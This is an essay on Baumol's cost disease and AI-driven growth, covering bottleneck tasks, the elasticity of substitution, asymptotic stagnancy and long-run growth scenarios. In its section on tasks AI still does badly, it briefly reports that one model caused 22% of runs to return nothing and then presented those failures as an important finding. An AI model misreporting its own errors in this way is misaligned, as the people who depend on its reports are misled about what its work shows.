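# Bottleneck Sectors and Baumol Effects in a Long-Run AI Economy Without Explosive Growth

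## Unequal productivity growth and Baumol's cost disease

Baumol's cost disease, or the Baumol effect, is the rise in the relative cost of activities whose productivity grows slowly while wages rise with productivity elsewhere in the economy. These activities often also take a rising share of spending. The effect is named after the American economist William Baumol, who developed the idea with William Bowen in a 1960s study of the performing arts. Other standard examples are health care, education, legal services, policing and repair work.

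Economists who model artificial intelligence (AI) have adopted this idea. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat AI as the latest stage of automation that has been under way for at least 200 years, and suggest that growth may be limited by "what is essential and yet hard to improve". If they are right, AI could become enormously productive at most work while the economy as a whole kept growing at a finite, perhaps modest, rate. The work AI did not take over would become scarce and expensive, and would account for most spending. This conclusion rests on a few assumptions that are easiest to see in Baumol's original model, which is simple enough to work through by hand.

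### Two sectors and one wage

Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, divided the economy into a progressive sector, where output per hour of work rises steadily, and a stagnant sector, where it rises only occasionally. He thought an activity's sector depends on the nature of the work. Labour is only a means of making an air conditioner, and buyers do not care how many hours it took, so the maker can keep reducing them. In teaching or live music, the labour is close to being the product. A half-hour quintet takes five players a total of two and a half hours of labour, and audiences do not want it performed in less. Baumol (1995), in *Health Care as a Handicraft Industry*, added that some work is hard to standardise because a doctor or a mechanic must diagnose each problem before fixing it.

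This is the premise that AI puts most in doubt. Baumol called the difference a matter of degree, and wrote in 1995 that none of these services had been fully automated "at least so far".

The model's other important assumption is that wages in the two sectors are equal, since workers can change jobs and wages therefore cannot drift apart forever. In Baumol's illustration, one industry makes cars and another performs Haydn quartets. Output per hour in the car industry rises 4% a year, and so does the car workers' wage, so the labour cost of a car stays the same. The musicians' pay rises just as fast, but they give no more performances a week than before, so each performance costs 4% more every year, even if nobody is greedy or wasteful. If the musicians' pay rose only 2% a year, the cost of a performance would still rise 2% a year.

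The stagnant sector produces aL₁ and the progressive sector bL₂e^(rt), where L₁ and L₂ are the hours worked in each, a and b are constants, and r is the rate of productivity growth. If both pay the same wage W, a unit costs W/a in the stagnant sector and W/(be^(rt)) in the progressive one. The ratio of the first cost to the second is (b/a)e^(rt), which grows without limit. W cancels, so the stagnant sector's relative cost rises however fast wages grow, provided they move together in the two sectors. The prediction has held up reasonably well. In *Baumol's Diseases*, Nordhaus (2006) found that relative prices rose in the stagnant sectors of the US economy between 1948 and 2001.

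Whether this slows the economy depends on how buyers respond to the higher price. Baumol considered two cases. If people keep spending the same fraction of their money on each kind of output, the stagnant sector's output shrinks relative to the other's and may almost vanish, as stately homes and made-to-measure clothes nearly have. If people insist on having the two in a constant ratio, labour keeps moving into the stagnant sector and growth falls towards zero.

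### A worked example

Coey (2025), in an essay on cost disease and AI, uses houses and code as the two goods. Suppose people want exactly one unit of code with each house, and neither is useful alone. A worker in housing builds one house a year, and this rate never improves. A worker in code writes one unit a year at first, but productivity there grows at 4% a year. There are L workers, initially split equally between the sectors, so the economy at first produces L/2 houses and L/2 units of code a year.

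After t years a unit of code takes only e^(−0.04t) of a worker's year. A house together with its code therefore takes 1 + e^(−0.04t), and the L workers can produce

L / (1 + e^(−0.04t))

of these pairs a year. The exponential term shrinks towards zero, so output climbs from L/2 towards L and can at most double. The growth rate is 4% divided by (1 + e^(0.04t)), a special case of the formula in Baumol's 1967 article.

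| Year | Workers building houses | Price of a house in units of code | Output (start = 1) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 1.00 | 2.0% |
| 25 | 73% | 2.7 | 1.46 | 1.1% |
| 50 | 88% | 7.4 | 1.76 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 98% | 55 | 1.96 | 0.07% |

By year 100, fewer than 2% of workers write code, and they write about twice as much of it as half the workforce did at the start. Yet economic growth has nearly stopped, because the economy's growth rate is the average of its sectors' productivity growth rates, weighted by their shares of spending. The 4% productivity growth in coding adds 2 percentage points to overall growth at the start, when code accounts for half of spending, but only about 0.5 points after fifty years, when its share is 12%.

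The ceiling on output depends on how much labour the stagnant sector needed at the start, not on how fast code improves. If progress in code speeds up to 40% a year, the economy goes through the same stages as in the table in a tenth of the time. Growth starts at 20% and drops below 1% within ten years, and output stops at the same doubled level. If a tenth of workers had built houses in year 0, rather than half, output could have risen tenfold before growth died away.

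### Complements and substitutes

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily buyers replace one product with another. It is roughly the percentage by which the ratio of the quantities bought changes when the relative price changes by 1%. The fixed proportions in the example are an extreme case, in which σ is zero. Goods with σ below 1 are complements, like steering wheels and the rest of the car, since buyers still need a steering wheel when engines get cheaper. Goods with σ above 1 are substitutes. A live concert and a recording of it are substitutes for many listeners, and Baumol granted in 1967 that the mass media had raised productivity in this way "spectacularly".

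The dividing line is at 1 because σ determines how the split of spending changes when relative prices change. Suppose code gets 10% cheaper relative to houses. When σ is 1, people buy about 10% more code relative to houses, so the split of spending stays the same. The economy in the example then grows at 2% forever, with half its workers still writing code. When σ is below 1, the increase in code purchases is too small to offset the lower price, so code's share of spending shrinks and growth falls towards the rate of the stagnant sector, as it does with fixed proportions, but more gradually. When σ is above 1, code's share rises and growth climbs towards 4%.

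The same reasoning applies within a single industry, to the tasks (separate steps) that go into making a good or service. A bottleneck is a task or input that must expand for output to keep growing. The growth economist Charles Jones calls this a "weak link".

The value of σ can also change over time. Coey points out that a large productivity gap between sectors gives inventors a strong incentive to find better substitutes for the slow sector's output. Recorded music is one substitute that worked. But a substitute can itself include a stagnant task, in which case the cost disease recurs within the substitute. Baumol noted in the 1995 lecture that the costs of television broadcasting were rising at much the same rate as those of live performance. Transmission had become so cheap that the performers accounted for a growing part of the budget.

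### Rising cost and affordability

"Disease" is a somewhat misleading word. In the example, a house takes one worker a year to build in both year 0 and year 100, and only its price in code rises. A worker's pay still buys as many houses as before, and 55 times as much code. The economist Joan Robinson made the general point in a note to Baumol, which he retold in the magazine Policy Options: if productivity is rising everywhere, quickly in some industries and slowly in others, then everything takes less and less human labour to produce, and labour is the real cost.

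Baumol's 1995 lecture projected what would happen if the prices of American health care and education kept rising at their past rates for fifty years from 1990, while the quantities of both kept pace with everything else. Health care would go from 12% of national spending to more than 35%, and education from under 7% to nearly 30%. Yet Americans would have more of every good and service, including those two. Baumol said they would have more than 3.5 times as much, which looks too high, since the 2% annual growth he assumed compounds to about 2.7 times over fifty years. He kept the growth rate constant for simplicity, but admitted that it might well decline as the two services took up more of the economy, as it does in his 1967 model.

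The argument holds despite both problems because it rests on very few assumptions. David Bradford showed in 1969 that as long as productivity is growing in almost every sector and falling in none, an economy can have more of everything by moving some workers from the progressive sector to the stagnant one.

Even if a society can afford certain services, some of its households may not be able to. *Revisiting Baumol's Disease*, an article in the journal Intereconomics, discusses what could be done when growing inequality leaves poorer people unable to pay for them. Baumol expected that governments would have to channel some of the money for such services. The two-sector model cannot show this problem because everyone in it earns the same wage.

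Coey also concludes that a growth rate near zero is compatible with a transformed economy and great abundance. Growth statistics weight each product by its current share of spending, so a product that becomes nearly free also nearly drops out of the figures. Zero growth therefore need not look like today's economy on the edge of a recession. But the gains still have limits, because if σ stays below 1 and the supply of houses is capped, additional code is eventually worth very little to anyone.

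### Explosive and non-explosive growth

On a balanced growth path, output grows at a constant rate, and workers and owners of capital receive constant shares of income. Growth is explosive when the growth rate rises without bound. Aghion and his co-authors distinguish a milder form, in which the rate keeps rising but is finite at every date, from a stronger one, in which output becomes infinite at a finite date. "Non-explosive" means only that the growth rate stays bounded, so growth could still be far faster than any country has known.

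In these models, growth becomes explosive when no scarce input limits production. Investment can add machines but not people, so people limit output as long as some essential task needs them. If machines do every task, the economy can reinvest its output in more machines, which then produce more output. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, found that growth models consistently predict explosive growth once AI can replace people in most or all tasks, though they put the chance of it happening this century, given such AI, at about even. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats full automation as the condition for an explosion because of the Baumol effect: rapid progress on some tasks cannot sustain growth while essential tasks lag behind. This argument requires σ to be below 1. Aghion and his co-authors show that when σ equals 1,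 output can become infinite at a finite date even if people still do some of the tasks.

Even without explosive growth, the long-run outcomes differ enormously. Growth may fall to the rate at which people get better at their work. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) simulate a US economy in which 3% of tasks are never automated. Growth speeds up for decades but eventually falls back towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which they assume people improve. In Baumol's model, workers in the stagnant sector do not improve at all, so growth goes to zero.

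Growth may also stay near 2% a year, the average rise in American income per person since 1870. Electricity, antibiotics and the computer arrived in that time without visibly changing the rate. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Jones's point that a desktop machine now has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive. In one simulation by Aghion and his co-authors, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, and growth settles at 2% with about a third of income going to capital. They chose the pace of automation that gives 2%, so the simulation shows that automation and steady growth can coexist but is little evidence of how likely that is.

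Growth may also be very high and still finite. In Jones and Tonetti's baseline, the fraction of tasks done by people shrinks towards zero without reaching it, and growth in income per person approaches 19% a year, enough to double incomes every four years. But growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. Their simulations with incomplete, near-complete and full automation are almost impossible to tell apart for the first 75 years, so one could not tell from decades of ordinary growth which of them the economy was in. These results assume that machines improve at the rate seen across private business as a whole. When Jones and Tonetti assume the much faster rate of the computer industry, growth in the same baseline becomes explosive.

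For an economy with lasting bottlenecks, the main questions are how fast it eventually grows, what happens to the prices of things AI cannot supply, what work people do and what it pays, and how much the answers depend on the assumptions. Most of the disagreement is about the last question. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, holds that growth will not accelerate much until the vast majority of weak links have been automated. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement between the two groups largely to economists' view of bottlenecks as serious constraints. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes AI that can do all economically valuable work and reaches nearly the opposite of Baumol's result. In his model, the economy automates every bottleneck, and people may keep only "supplementary" work, which can stay fixed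 in quantity, at a bounded price, while everything else grows. Labour's share of income then falls towards zero.

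## Tasks that remain hard to automate

Real industries, unlike those in the example of houses and code, combine tasks that improve with tasks that do not. A building firm can use software to draw up the plans and order the bricks, but it still needs people to lay them. Economists who study AI therefore tend to analyze tasks rather than industries. The effect on growth depends on which tasks machines take over and how essential the remaining tasks are to output.

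### How a task passes from people to machines

The model that Jones and Tonetti use has two layers. In the upper layer, total output Y combines the outputs Yᵢ of many tasks:

Y = Z × (Σ αᵢYᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here αᵢ is the weight of task i, and Z stands for whatever else raises productivity, such as better products. The elasticity σ now measures substitution between tasks rather than between goods. Jones and Tonetti set it below 1, and at 0.3 in most of their calculations. The exponent (σ−1)/σ is then negative, so a task with enormous output adds almost nothing to the sum. A task with very little output dominates the sum and pushes Y towards zero, which makes every task essential.

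In the lower layer, people and machines compete for each task. A task's output is

Yᵢ = ψₖᵢKᵢ + ψₗᵢLᵢ

where Kᵢ and Lᵢ are the capital and labour assigned to it, and the two ψ terms are their productivities at that task. Either can do the task alone, so firms use whichever is cheaper. If a machine rents for r an hour and a worker earns w, a unit costs r/ψₖᵢ by machine and w/ψₗᵢ by hand, and the task switches when the first figure falls below the second.

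Suppose a clerk earns $30 an hour and processes ten forms an hour, at $3 a form. A machine that rents for $60 an hour takes over once it can process more than twenty forms an hour. If it can process only fifteen, it takes over when the clerk's wage passes $40. Rising wages can therefore automate a task even if the machine never improves, and a machine that can do a task well may stay idle because it costs too much. AI is already too expensive for some tasks. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) remarks that Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's leading model, is not worth its price for many tasks.

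The list of tasks in the model never changes. Tilling the soil counts as one task whether a farmer uses a hoe, an ox or a satellite-guided tractor, and each invention is a new way to do an old task. Jones and Tonetti kept the list fixed partly for simplicity. When tasks are complements, adding a new one could reduce output, because it would be one more thing that has to go right. A fixed list makes it hard to represent work that automation itself created, such as repairing computers. It also rules out any task going back from machines to people.

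### The gain from infinitely productive machines

An extreme case shows how much the essential tasks matter. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at some group of tasks, which accounted for a fraction s of all costs beforehand, and nothing else changes. In a competitive economy, a group's cost share equals its share of the sum in the first equation. Infinity raised to a negative power is zero, so the automated group drops out of the sum and leaves the fraction 1−s:

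Y_new^((σ−1)/σ) = (1−s) × Y_old^((σ−1)/σ)

Raising both sides to the power σ/(σ−1) gives the gain in output:

Y_new / Y_old = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

If tasks with a small share s of total costs become infinitely productive, the percentage gain in output is roughly s multiplied by σ/(1−σ), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. At σ = 0.5 the gain is about equal to s, so infinite productivity in 2% of the economy raises output by about 2%.

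Jones and Tonetti consider two cases. The first is software, which they put at 2% of GDP. That figure is based on the publishing industry, which includes software companies, so it leaves out programmers who work for banks and carmakers. The second is cognitive labour, meaning anything a remote worker could do on a computer. Labour receives about two thirds of GDP, and they assume half of this, or one third of GDP, pays for cognitive work.

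| σ | Output after automating software (before = 1) | Output after automating cognitive labour (before = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.009 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.50 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.38 |
| 0.9 | 1.20 | 38 |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

(Jones and Tonetti print 1.18 for cognitive labour at σ = 0.3, but the formula gives 1.19.)

At σ = 0.3, making a third of the economy infinitely productive raises total output by only 19%. At σ = 1 there is no bound, and making even one minor task infinitely productive makes output infinite. The bound becomes too loose to be useful well before σ reaches 1, because its exponent, σ/(1−σ), is 3 at σ = 0.75, 9 at 0.9 and 99 at 0.99. Any argument from this formula that AI will have small effects therefore depends on the value assumed for σ.

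The assumption that nothing else changes is also a problem, because the formula holds the output of the remaining tasks fixed, which amounts to leaving the displaced workers idle. This hardly matters for software, but it matters a lot for cognitive labour. If the displaced half of the workforce moved into the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, with no extra capital, the same model at σ = 0.3 would give a gain of 48% rather than 19%. Former accountants may not make good electricians, at least for some years, so the true gain probably lies between the two figures.

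The difference grows with the number of tasks automated. If machines became infinitely productive at 95% of tasks, the formula would give 3.6 times the original output. But if people had originally done all the tasks and then all moved into the remaining 5%, output would rise to about 72 times its original level. Both figures are finite, which is Jones and Tonetti's point, but the second is about 20 times the first.

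### Asymptotic stagnancy

Many activities combine a part that machines keep making cheaper with a part that needs a constant amount of human work. At first, the productivity of such an activity can grow faster than almost any other in the economy. As the human work comes to make up most of the cost, productivity growth slows until it is close to that of a string quartet, which needs as many players as it ever did. Baumol, Blackman and Wolff (1985) introduced the term "asymptotic stagnancy" for this pattern in *Unbalanced Growth Revisited*.

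The standard example was television, which combined cheap transmission with costly performers. Baumol explained in *Performing Arts* (2018) that an hour of broadcasting needs both an hour of programming and an hour of transmission. Neither can replace the other, so further savings on transmission soon have little effect on the total cost.

Suppose reviewing a set of contracts costs $100, of which $80 pays for computing and $20 for a lawyer who checks the result. Computing costs fall 30% a year, the lawyer's pay rises 2% a year, and the checking always takes the same time. After five years the review costs about $36, and the lawyer accounts for 62% of it. After ten years it costs less than $27, and the lawyer's share is 92%. The total cost stops falling between the eleventh and twelfth years and then rises, eventually by almost 2% a year, even though computing costs are still falling 30% a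 year.

Faster progress in computing would bring the cost to its lowest point sooner but would not make that point much lower, because the lawyer's $20 sets a floor. Only a reduction in checking time would lower it substantially. Extrapolating from the first five years, when the cost fell by almost two thirds, would badly underestimate later costs.

An activity that has become stagnant in this way can still help the rest of the economy. The Bank of England paper *Must the growth rate decline?* shows that overall productivity growth may rise as resources move into some stagnant industries. This can happen when those industries sell to other firms, because even a slow improvement in a service such as accounting benefits every firm that buys it.

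### How much growth automation has produced since 1950

If essential tasks hold output back, past growth should have depended on machines taking over more of those tasks, as well as on machines getting better at the tasks they already did. Jones and Tonetti test this with official data on American private business from 1950 to 2023. Total factor productivity (TFP), or output relative to combined capital and labour, grew by 1.2% a year over that period.

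One of their results looks odd at first: the moment of automation adds nothing to growth. A task switches when the machine and the worker cost the same, so the firm saves nothing by switching on that day. The gain comes later, because the machine goes on improving faster than the worker would have. TFP growth therefore has two parts:

TFP growth = baseline + capital share × (machine improvement − human improvement)

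The baseline is the rate at which people get better at their tasks, plus the growth of Z.

To estimate the baseline, Jones and Tonetti start from the 2.3% annual growth in labour productivity adjusted for labour's share of income. Some of that growth occurred only because automation concentrated the same workers on fewer tasks. In the model this effect equals x/(1−σ), where x is the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. They put x at 1.7%, and dividing by 0.7, the value of 1−σ, gives 2.4%. This slightly exceeds the full 2.3%, so the baseline is at most about −0.1% a year. Improving machines must then explain all of TFP growth. Since capital received 35% of income on average, this requires machines to have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at their respective tasks. The gap is also at least 3 points in each of the five industries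 Jones and Tonetti examine, from 3.2 in agriculture to 9.5 in computers.

People have barely improved, which is less strange than it sounds because the official data already take out the effect of more schooling. Jones and Tonetti ask how much better a graduate today is than a graduate in 1950 at inverting matrices or writing essays without a computer, and the answer is probably not much.

They then ask what would have happened if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, while machines and people improved at their actual rates. Machines would have made the already automated tasks cheaper, and spending on them would have shrunk. Capital's share of income would have fallen to almost nothing by 2023, instead of rising to 42%. Machine improvement adds to TFP growth in proportion to that share, so its contribution would have shrunk too. The sector would have lost 87% of its TFP growth. For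 individual industries, they stop new automation in 1987, except in agriculture, and the losses are smaller: 57% in motor vehicles, 50% in software and 20% in computers.

These figures depend heavily on x, which comes from a language model. Jones and Tonetti asked OpenAI's Deep Research to list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far each was automated in each decade. By its estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic" and plan to repeat it many times to see how much the answers vary. The printed instructions give some reason for doubt. Those for motor vehicles tell the model to consider what fraction of farms had automated each task. They also require every task to have existed in 1950 and tell the model not to overlook tasks that are now fully mechanised, which may tilt the list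 towards work that machines have since taken over.

If the true automation rate were half the estimate x, the lower bound on the gap between machines and people in private business would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and in software it would be negative. The baseline could then be as high as 1.1%, nearly all of TFP growth. Jones and Tonetti report no result for the freeze calculation in this case, but with a gap that small the minimum loss would be below 5%.

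The estimate also depends on σ. At σ = 0.1 the gap is at least 2.2 points, and the freeze removes at least 57% of growth. At σ = 0.5 the loss is 134%, so productivity would have fallen after 1950. That would also require the baseline to have shrunk by at least 0.9% a year for seventy years, which is hard to believe. The accounting therefore gives sensible results only if σ is fairly low or the language model overestimated the pace of automation. The general claim that growth has needed machines to take on new tasks seems sound, and most of economic history supports it, but the 87% figure is much less certain.

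### Evidence on σ

Nobody has directly measured the elasticity between tasks, σ, for the whole economy, but economists have produced thousands of estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour. Jones and Tonetti treat these estimates as an upper limit on σ. When machines get cheaper relative to workers, firms use more machines for the tasks machines already do and also assign them some new ones. The estimates capture both responses, but σ covers only the first.

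*Cointegrated Factor Augmenting Productivity Growth and Task Based Technical Change* (Young 2025) reviews two large surveys of estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor. One, by Gechert and colleagues, collects 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. Three quarters of them are below 1, and the average is about 0.5 after correcting for journals' preference for certain results. Correcting for differences in method as well gives 0.3, the figure Jones and Tonetti use. The other survey covers only the United States and gives a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87.

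Young's own estimates use data on 61 private industries from 1987 to 2021. Young compares twelve versions of the production process, which differ in how they group capital, labour and purchased inputs and in whether each elasticity is above or below 1. The two that fit best put the capital–labour elasticity at about 0.43 and 0.47. Prices and quantities alone cannot separate substitution from technical change, so Young has to assume that unexpected changes in the productivity of the three kinds of input are unrelated to one another. Young calls this assumption heroic too. Relaxing it while holding the elasticities fixed changes little, but this does not show that the elasticities are right.

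The task model gains some support from its ability to explain a puzzle in the same data. With an elasticity this low, the measured productivity of capital must have fallen by about 1% a year, which seems implausible in the computer age. The elasticity would have to be above 1.38 for the productivity of both capital and labour to have risen, and few studies find a value that high. Automation can explain the fall because firms that spread their capital over more tasks have less of it for each one, which appears in the data as declining capital productivity if σ is below 1.

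Young's results are harder to reconcile with the claim that automation produced most past growth. In the best-fitting version, the shifting of tasks between inputs accounts for about a sixth of TFP growth, or perhaps a third. In the second-best version, it can account for all of that growth. The comparison with Jones and Tonetti is not exact, since their 87% includes all the later improvement of machines at the tasks the machines took over.

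The amount of computing has grown enormously, yet the economy spends a smaller share of its income on it than before the boom of the late 1990s, as one would expect with σ below 1. Computers' owners received 3.7% of income in American private business before the boom, 4.3% at its height and 3.0% recently, according to figures that Jones and Tonetti cite.

So σ is very probably below 1, and 0.3 is a reasonable guess, but the remaining uncertainty makes a large difference to the formula's result. Making cognitive labour infinitely productive raises output by 39% if σ is 0.45, and fifteenfold if σ is 0.87, the top of the American range. The formula also assumes that σ stays the same however cheap a task becomes. Estimates from past data cannot confirm this, because no economy has yet had a third of its work become nearly free.

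### Tasks that AI still does badly

AI can now prove major theorems and complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day, so how hard a task is for people is a poor guide to how hard it will be for AI. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judges that the newest models are almost as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks that a person can do with a computer. Mollick notes that this leaves out physical work, dealing with other people, and most jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many.

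Even in computer-based work, AI often does part of a job well without finishing it to a professional standard. The research group Epoch AI gave six models eleven tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and its staff graded the results as they would a colleague's. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) summarized the outcome as "not yet". The best two models met 65% of the requirements on average, and *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

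The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks requiring judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of runs returned nothing. It then presented the failures as an important finding about the models under test. Claude Fable 5.1, given many examples of Epoch's graphic style, crammed so much into a chart that it no longer communicated anything. A person has to find and fix such mistakes. This makes the activity a candidate for asymptotic stagnancy, because checking still takes an employee's time even if the draft costs almost nothing.

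Other tests find similar weaknesses. *Introducing Real-SWE* (Specific Labs, 2026) uses software problems from companies' private code, where an agent has to work out each firm's own rules for matters such as billing and tax. The best system solved 38.8%, though the test has only ten tasks. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) covers professional tasks in eleven valuable fields, including law, finance and chip design, and the best model scored 12% when the test was introduced. Its tasks are deliberately very hard, so a low score is weak evidence about ordinary work in those fields. None of these tests measures the share of the economy's costs that goes to tasks AI cannot do, which the formula requires.

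### "Not yet" and "never"

The trend at Epoch suggests that many of these failures are temporary. In February 2026, a researcher there tried to hand over parts of the job to AI, and it failed every task. Hong and colleagues report that by October, Fable 5.1 was producing one basic kind of chart well enough that Epoch dropped that task from the test and partly automated it in daily work. In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two in the title, met the standard for employees. The October average of 65% also didn't mean that 65% of the work was automated, since the models may have met the easier requirements first. Given this progress, though, it is hard to see why models would never meet the rest.

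Physical work might take much longer to automate than cognitive work. Moravec's paradox is the observation that machines often struggle with movement and perception, which people find effortless, but do well at mathematics and chess. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, divides tasks into cognitive and physical, and supposes that a robot needs ten million times as much computing to replace an hour of physical labour as AI needs to replace an hour of cognitive labour. In Bara's example, with computing power growing about 22% a year, cognitive work becomes automatable after 11.5 years and physical work after 92. If automating some essential physical task would take infinite computing, people do that task forever.

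The distinction between tasks that need a very large amount of computing and tasks that no amount could automate is useful, because growth in computing eventually meets any finite requirement. The dates are not reliable. Bara starts with a world total of 10²² operations a year, but the underlying estimate is for operations per second. Correcting this and leaving the rest of the example unchanged reduces 92 years to about six. The example also covers only about half a million full-time workers, and a larger workforce would make the date later.

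Jones and Tonetti express the same distinction through the machine's productivity relative to a person's at the very hardest task. If that ratio is above zero and machines keep improving relative to people, the switching rule eventually hands the task to a machine. If machines can never do the task at all, people remain a bottleneck permanently. (Restrepo's model, by contrast, assumes that every bottleneck falls.)

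Jones and Tonetti think people are likely to keep doing work such as comforting a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate deal and playing professional sport. They claim only that this will last for several decades. The reasons vary widely. Rewiring an old building is hard because it takes dexterity in awkward spaces, but a good enough robot could do it. A robot could also play excellent tennis, but it would not replace professional players, because spectators come to watch people. If any of these tasks stays human forever, the reason is more likely to be customer preferences or legal requirements than the limits of machines.

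## The growth rate such an economy settles at

An economy's growth rate in the very long run depends on what happens to the fraction of tasks that people still do. If that fraction stops falling at some level above zero, growth ends up slow. If it reaches zero, growth explodes. If it keeps shrinking without ever reaching zero, either outcome is possible.

### Steady growth from automation alone

In Aghion and colleagues' simplest model, neither machines nor workers improve. One unit of capital makes one unit of any task that machines can do, and one worker makes one unit of any other task. The number of workers, L, stays fixed, and only the automation share, β, changes. Tasks combine into output by the formula in the previous section, with σ below 1.

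The workers divide evenly among the human tasks, so each task gets L/(1−β) of them. When this goes into the output formula, the human tasks together count for as much as

L / (1−β)^(1/(1−σ))

workers would if people did everything. Suppose machines take over a constant fraction θ of the remaining human tasks each year (the quantity called x in the last section). This effective labour force then grows at θ/(1−σ) a year. Firms reinvest part of their output, so capital eventually grows at the same rate, and so does output:

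long-run growth = θ/(1−σ)

With θ at 1% and σ at 0.5, the economy grows 2% a year. Automating 1% of the remaining human tasks each year halves their number about every 69 years. Each remaining task then has twice as many workers, which doubles its output. Half as many scarce tasks now limit production, which at σ = 0.5 doubles effective labour again. Effective labour therefore quadruples in 69 years, which is growth of 2% a year. With θ still at 1%, growth would be 1.4% at σ = 0.3 and 4% at σ = 0.75.

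The result requires automation to continue forever at the same proportional pace, however hard the remaining tasks are. If automation stops, growth in this model falls to zero. Investment also has to keep up, a point Aghion et al. credit to Restrepo. If firms invest 21% of output and 5% of capital wears out each year, capital can grow by at most 16% a year, even when machines do nearly everything. Automating faster than that would only make machines the scarce input.

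The most demanding condition is that automation must be the only kind of technical change. Aghion and colleagues admit that this is too extreme, since farmers replaced the plough with the tractor and the tractor with the combine harvester. They therefore also let productivity at every task rise at a rate g. If income shares stay constant, then

growth of output = g + β × growth of capital

If capital kept pace with output, growth would equal g/(1−β), where β is the share of tasks that machines do. With g at 1%, growth would be 2% when machines do half of all tasks, 5% when they do 80% and 10% when they do 90%. Growth speeds up because a growing share of production relies on an input that the economy can make. In a simulation with g at 2%, growth rises faster and faster for 150 years, until automation is switched off.

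Another of their simulations alternates thirty years of automation with thirty years without it, while productivity rises 0.4% a year throughout. It produces periods of slow growth with a high capital share, somewhat like recent American experience. They note that other parameter values produce a wide range of outcomes, so the resemblance is weak evidence.

### Better machines and wider automation together

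American growth was steady for more than a century even though machines kept improving. Benjamin Jones, one of Aghion's co-authors, and Xiaojie Liu proposed an explanation for why it didn't accelerate in a 2024 article, *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change*. As Jones and Tonetti summarise it, automation raises capital's share of income, while better machines lower it because spending on the tasks they make cheaper shrinks. If the two effects cancel, growth is balanced, even when automation is far from complete.

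Aghion and his co-authors noticed this possibility but thought such an exact balance unlikely in practice. Jones and Liu later built a model in which automation results from innovation, so the pace of automation no longer has to be assumed.

Jones and Liu also estimated that the average productivity of machines at their tasks in manufacturing has hardly grown since 1960. This may be compatible with Jones and Tonetti's estimate that machines improve at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, despite the apparent conflict. The average can stay flat while every machine improves if firms keep adding tasks at which machines have only just become good enough to use. Jones and Liu's estimate assumes that automation and better machines are the only sources of productivity growth.

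Both models fit a more general rule, which follows from Jones and Tonetti's equations. If σ is below 1 and income shares are constant, then

growth of income per person = improvement of people + θ/(1−σ)

"Improvement of people" here includes any general progress that makes human tasks more productive. Machine improvement does not appear in the rule and affects long-run growth only indirectly, by making it worthwhile to hand more tasks to machines. How θ behaves as the human tasks run out therefore determines the long-run rate.

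### Three endings

In the models above, the modeler chooses θ. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a feedback loop determines it instead. A fixed share of output pays for research, which produces ideas that improve machines quickly and people slowly, so firms shift more tasks from people to machines. This raises output, which increases the research budget. In the version they fit to American private business, a 1% larger stock of ideas makes machines about 4.1% more productive and people 0.5% more productive.

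The growth rate the economy settles at depends on how good machines can become at the hardest tasks. Jones and Tonetti simulate three possibilities, each with two speeds of machine improvement.

| Fraction of tasks done by people | Machines improve as in private business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Stops falling at 3% | Growth falls back to 0.5% a year or less | Growth falls back to 0.5% a year or less |
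| Shrinks towards zero | Growth approaches 19% a year | Output becomes infinite around 2060 |
| Reaches zero | Growth explodes, but not for at least 75 years | Output becomes infinite around 2060 |

**When some tasks stay human.** Once the human fraction stops falling, θ is zero, and the improvement of people is the only remaining source of growth. Before then, output still rises to about 3.6 times its original level if people keep 5% of tasks and σ is 0.3, based on the last section's formula, which leaves displaced workers idle.

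In the simulation, those workers move to the remaining tasks, and the gain is much larger. The share of tasks done by people falls from about 19% today to 3%, so effective labour rises by a factor of (19/3)^(1/0.7), or about 14. Income rises by roughly another fifth as capital's share disappears. Income per person therefore ends up around 17 times higher, not counting any improvement in people themselves. Growth would fall to near zero only after a rise in income about as large as the one since 1870.

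The final rate of 0.5% a year is Jones and Tonetti's assumption about how fast people improve, which they chose by introspection. Their own equations imply a lower rate in the very long run. People improve by 0.5% a year only while the stock of ideas grows by 1% a year, and ideas depend on research spending, whose growth slows as the economy's does. With the paper's parameters, 1% population growth and a capital share of zero, the growth rate is about 0.2% a year. Total output then grows by 1.2% a year, ideas grow a third as fast, and people improve half as fast as ideas grow.

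This calculation is not in the paper. Whether incomes grow at 0.5% or 0.2% a year makes little difference to anyone alive today, but they double every 140 years at the higher rate and take almost 350 at the lower. If the population stopped growing, the long-run rate would be zero.

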